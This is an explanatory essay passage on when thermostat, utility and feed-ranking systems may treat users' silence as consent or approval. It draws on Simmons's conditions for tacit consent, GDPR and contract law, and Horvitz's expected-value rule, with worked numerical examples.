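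Occasional questions seem to do little harm. *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback* (Deng and Murari, 2021) reports a test with 50,000 customers in which one group heard a question such as "Did that answer your question?" after fewer than 1 percent of interactions. Over eight weeks, this group and one that heard no questions didn't differ significantly in how much they used the assistant or how often they came back the next day. In a separate, non-randomised analysis of usage logs, the least active customers became more willing to answer as the number of questions rose to three a week, but not beyond that. Even five questions a week, though, is far fewer than a thermostat would ask if it checked every adjustment.

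A survey question can also prompt silent residents to start overriding changes. A resident who reads "Would you rather have had the old temperature tonight?" learns that the temperature changed, and may then override the next change. The company can measure this effect by leaving a random group of silent households unasked, as Deng and Murari did with their customers, and comparing how often the two groups override afterwards. If the households that were asked override much more, many of the unasked households probably hadn't noticed the change.

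## Deciding when silence is enough to act on

Suppose a thermostat company concludes that 83 percent of its silent users would approve of a cooler evening schedule. Before changing the schedule, the company has to decide whether their silence is good enough evidence that they approve, and whether their silence gives it permission.

Permission and approval can differ. A man may be nearly certain that his neighbour would like her hedge trimmed, but that doesn't entitle him to trim it while she is away. A household that joins a utility's program for the payments may dislike every event, even though it has given the utility permission to run them.

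### When silence gives permission

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in connection with government, since few citizens have expressly agreed to obey one. John Locke (1689), in the *Second Treatise of Government*, argued that anyone who owns or uses any part of a country tacitly consents to its laws, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway. The consent lasts only as long as the ownership or use, so a landowner who gives up the land is free to join another country. A company that treats continued use of its app as agreement to its terms relies on similar reasoning.

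Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, objects that, on this account, people consent regardless of what they intend, and even without knowing it. He takes consent to mean deliberately giving someone else a right to act where normally only you may.

Silence can still be consent on his view. A chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed and must attend. Simmons gives five conditions for silence to count in this way:

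1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The way to object is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for the person.

The fourth condition would fail if members could object only by performing a perfect back handspring, and the fifth would fail if objectors lost their jobs and went to prison. But a member who keeps quiet because he is nervous or fears the chairman won't give him a lift to the station has still consented.

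These conditions resemble the four steps from discomfort to a reaction, but they apply to each person separately. If 90 percent of households read a notice, a utility may have good evidence about what most of them think, but silence from the 10 percent who didn't read it still isn't consent.

Some philosophers give silence more weight. Michael Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can overturn. A company that took this view would have to drop the presumption for any group in which a survey found many unhappy silent users. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That definition may work for governments, because nearly everyone knows they live under one, but many people don't know that a company is adjusting their thermostat.

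A company could also set consent aside and argue that residents would accept its schedule if asked. Simmons discusses a similar argument in Hanna Pitkin's reading of Locke, where people must obey a government because it keeps to terms that rational people would accept, whether or not they have agreed to them. He thinks Pitkin misreads Locke. Whatever Locke meant, the company's argument is only as good as its evidence that residents would approve of the schedule.

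### Three systems compared

The table applies the five conditions to a thermostat that changes its own schedule, a utility event with a message beforehand, and a feed ranker.

| Condition | Thermostat schedule | Utility event | Feed ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is called for | Often not, if learning is on by default | Yes, if they read the message | Rarely, since nobody asks |
| Has a set period and a known way to object | No set period, but most can find the ring | Until the event ends, on the thermostat or in the app | No set period, and few people use the controls |
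| Knows when the period ends | It never ends | Yes | It never ends |
| Can object easily | Yes, with access to the controls | Yes, unless the utility locks the thermostat | For one post, but not for the ranking as a whole |
| Faces no extreme cost | Yes | Usually, though they may lose a payment | Usually, though leaving may mean losing touch with people |

The utility event is the case most like the board meeting. It also depends least on silence when households have signed up, because they expressly consented by enrolling. When a utility enrols people by default, as in the Sacramento pricing trial, silence is the only evidence of consent. Many of those households seem to have stayed because they weren't paying attention, so the first condition probably failed for them. It also fails for shifts that people can't perceive, and for a flatmate who never gets the account holder's messages. The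 fourth condition failed for the Xcel customers in Colorado while their thermostats were locked.

People can object to a thermostat schedule or a feed at any time. That is good for them, but it also means there is no point at which their silence begins to count as agreement.

Simmons allows an exception to the conditions when the person confirms that her silence means consent. If a resident turns on a setting labeled "Adjust by up to one degree without asking me", the system doesn't have to interpret her later silence about a one-degree change.

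### The legal position

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter standard for consent than Simmons does. It defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The preamble says that "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." Consent also isn't free if the person can't refuse without detriment, whereas Simmons rules it out only when refusing would have extreme consequences. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

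In *Verbraucherzentrale v. Planet49* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered whether a pre-ticked box could establish consent. The box appeared when people entered an online lottery, and it allowed the organiser to track their browsing on advertisers' websites. A German appeal court had accepted it, partly because users would realise that they could untick it. The EU court held that consent requires active behaviour, because nobody can establish objectively whether a person who leaves a tick in place has agreed. She may not have read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't enough either, because consent must relate specifically to the use of the data. Designers who infer preferences from silence face the same doubt about whether people noticed, and the court resolved it against the company.

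Contract law starts from a similar rule but allows exceptions. The Ninth Circuit (2019), a US federal appeals court, repeated that under California law, silence or inaction generally isn't acceptance of a contract. It cited its 2017 decision in a case against Samsung. According to Courthouse News, the judges in that case held that an arbitration clause in a brochure did not bind a phone buyer who had said nothing about it.

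Benjamin Davis (2017), in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, reproduces the exceptions from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. Silence accepts an offer only if:

- the person takes the benefit of services that she had a reasonable opportunity to reject, with reason to know that the provider expected payment;
- the person making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and she stays silent intending to accept; or
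- previous dealings or other circumstances make it reasonable to expect her to speak up if she doesn't accept.

The rule for international sales of goods is much the same. UNCITRAL (2004), the United Nations commission on trade law, describes a New York case in which previous dealings created a duty to object promptly, so a company's delay counted as acceptance. But Schlechtriem (1998) writes in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods* that someone making an offer can't bind people just by stating in it that silence will count as assent.

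None of these exceptions fits a household that is unaware of small changes to its heating. It has had no reasonable opportunity to reject the changes, and it can't intend to accept something it doesn't know about. A utility has a better case under the third exception if it has messaged the same customer before every event for years and she has opted out of some. Even then, the rule determines whether she has a contract, not whether she likes the events.

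### Actions that need no consent

On Simmons's definition, consent matters only in areas where the person giving it is normally the only one free to act. A grid operator can start another power station without permission from each household that uses the electricity. Similarly, if a driver has asked for a full battery by 7 am, the charging software doesn't need fresh permission for every hour it chooses.

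A company that uses records about its readers to rank a feed needs a legal ground to do so in Europe, even if it compares itself to a newspaper editor, who doesn't ask readers to approve the order of the front page. Consent is one of six grounds in the GDPR. The other five apply when the company needs the data to perform a contract with the person, comply with the law, protect someone's life or other vital interests, carry out a public task, or pursue a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights don't override. Direct marketing and fraud prevention can both be legitimate interests, but the assessment also depends on whether the person could reasonably expect the use.

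A thermostat company can often store a resident's settings without separate consent, because it needs them to provide the service she bought. That doesn't entitle the company to make her flat colder. Even when an action needs no consent, her silence about it is no stronger evidence that she approves.

### A rule for acting on uncertain approval

Once a company may act, it has to decide whether its evidence is strong enough. Horvitz addressed this problem at Microsoft with LookOut, a program that reads an email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, compares the expected value of acting and not acting, counting the cases in which the user wants help and those in which she doesn't. Above a certain probability, acting is better. For a background system, the rule is to act if

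P(approves) × benefit > P(disapproves) × harm

The benefit is how much the system's action would help a person who approves of it, compared with doing nothing, and the harm is how much it would hurt a person who disapproves.

The earlier estimate was a 17 percent chance of disapproval for a user who has been quiet for a month, when many unhappy users can never react. If acting has a benefit of 1 when the user approves and a harm of 2 when the user disapproves, the expected benefit is 0.83 and the expected harm is 0.34, so the company should act. If the harm is 10, the expected harm rises to 1.70, so the company should not act. The break-even harm is 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9.

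Under the other model of the same quiet month, the chance of disapproval is about 1 percent, which raises the break-even harm to 99. If the harm is 2, the company should act under either model, so it doesn't need to find out which is right. If the harm is 10, the decision depends on which model is right, so it is worth paying for a survey to learn why people are quiet.

The harm in the formula must be the average over everyone who disapproves, which can be far from the typical harm. Suppose 16 of the 17 percent would suffer a harm of 2, but the last 1 percent are frail people who would suffer a harm of 100. The expected harm is then 0.16 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.32, so the company should not act, although nearly everyone who disapproves would be only mildly uncomfortable.

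The rule can also give the wrong answer if the company counts its own gains as the benefit, because Horvitz's calculation concerns value to the user. A utility may reasonably include benefits to other customers, such as a lower risk of blackouts, but should list them separately. Otherwise, a large enough saving would justify making any household cold.

### Reversal, notice and small steps

Suppose the harm of 10 builds up evenly over 30 evenings, so that someone who reverses the change after three evenings suffers a harm of 1. An undo button on its own would still help almost none of the 17 percent, because in that model nearly all of them can't react.

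A message that explains the change and contains the undo button could reach some of the unhappy users. If half of them see it and reverse the change after three evenings, the expected harm falls from 1.70 to 0.17 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10), or 0.94, which is still more than the expected benefit of 0.83. If 80 percent do so, the harm falls to 0.48 and the company should act.

Giving users notice also makes the remaining silence more informative. Of 100 users, 83 approve and about 3 disapprove but still haven't reacted, so the chance that a silent user disapproves is now about 4 percent.

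Smaller changes help if harm grows faster than benefit. Suppose lowering the temperature by 2 degrees has a possible benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 10, and that the benefit is proportional to the change while the harm is proportional to its square. Lowering it by half a degree then has a possible benefit of 0.25 and a possible harm of 0.625. Weighted by their probabilities, these become 0.21 and 0.11, so the change is worth making. A second half-degree adds the same benefit but a further harm of 1.875. The weighted values for this step are 0.21 and 0.32, so the controller should stop after the first half-degree.

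A controller that changes the temperature in steps will stop only if it measures harm from the original temperature. If it measures from each new temperature instead, it will calculate a harm of 0.625 for every step and approve them all.

Horvitz recommends a different kind of small step, "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut can't work out when a meeting is, it opens the calendar to the most likely week instead of guessing the hour. A thermostat could similarly suggest a cooler schedule without switching to it.

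### Choosing between a default and a question

LookOut has a third option besides acting and doing nothing, which is to ask. If people answer honestly, the company acts only in the homes that approve, so a question removes the harm but costs everyone some attention. Asking is better than acting when

cost of the question < P(disapproves) × harm

and better than doing nothing when

cost of the question < P(approves) × benefit

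If the harm is 2, a company should ask the person when the burden of answering is less than 0.34, and otherwise act without asking. If the harm is 10, it should ask when the burden is less than 0.83, and otherwise do nothing.

The table shows the total result for 100 households if a question costs each of them 0.1.

| Policy | Harm of 2 | Harm of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Change every home | 49 | −87 |
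| Change no homes | 0 | 0 |
| Survey a small sample, then treat every home alike | 49 | 0 |
| Require everyone to choose | 73 | 73 |
| Invite everyone to choose, and change only homes that say yes (40 percent reply) | 23 | 23 |

An occasional survey prevents the worst mistake with little effort, because the company learns which default to use. The survey can't give each household what it wants, and people outside the sample still haven't given permission. Requiring a choice does best here, but only because the question takes little effort and everyone answers it correctly.

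Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that whether to set a default or ask people to choose depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from errors. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules* (2014), he adds that a default is often better when a subject is complex and unfamiliar, since people may make serious mistakes if they have to choose. The case for asking is stronger when people understand the subject and their situations differ.

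By that test, an active choice suits room temperature, because residents know whether they are cold and their preferences differ. A default may be better for an electricity tariff, which is more complicated. A feed user can't rank every post, but she can probably say whether she wants fewer posts about politics.

Letting people set limits once combines some of these advantages. A question with a burden of 0.9 isn't worth asking before a single event, but if the answer covers 30 events, the burden is only 0.03 per event. A resident might allow the utility to lower her heating to 19 °C for up to two hours. Her silence during an event within those limits then has the confirmation that Simmons describes.

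But a limit only shows what she permits, and it may be the edge of what she will tolerate or a figure the app suggested. The company still has to estimate what she would like within the range she allows, and check occasionally that the range is right.

### People who would rather not be asked

Many people have good reasons not to want these questions. Their attention is limited, the stakes are often small, and they may trust the company to know more about tariffs or heat pumps than they do. Sunstein argues that institutions may be acting paternalistically when they insist that people choose, because they override the wishes of those who would rather not. Requiring an answer about every schedule change could override that wish several times a week.

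This is a strong argument against constant questions, but a company can't use silence to establish that it applies. A resident who doesn't answer three requests may want the company to decide for her, or may never have seen them. If the company infers from her silence that she doesn't want to be asked, and acts on that basis, it is again treating silence as permission. It is safer to ask her once whether she wants future questions. Sunstein considers active choosing much less objectionable when people can decline to choose and take a default instead.

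People may also want to delegate less than companies suppose. Sunstein reports that most people rejected "predictive shopping", in which a company would use records of their previous choices to shop for them, in favour of choosing for themselves. They may be happier to delegate a half-degree change in temperature, since shopping spends their money. But the result counts against assuming that people always prefer convenience.

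Choosing can also be valuable in itself, because people learn about a subject and develop their own preferences by making decisions. This is a reason to offer a resident the choice occasionally even if she usually delegates it, perhaps at the start of each heating season, when last year's answer may no longer suit the household.
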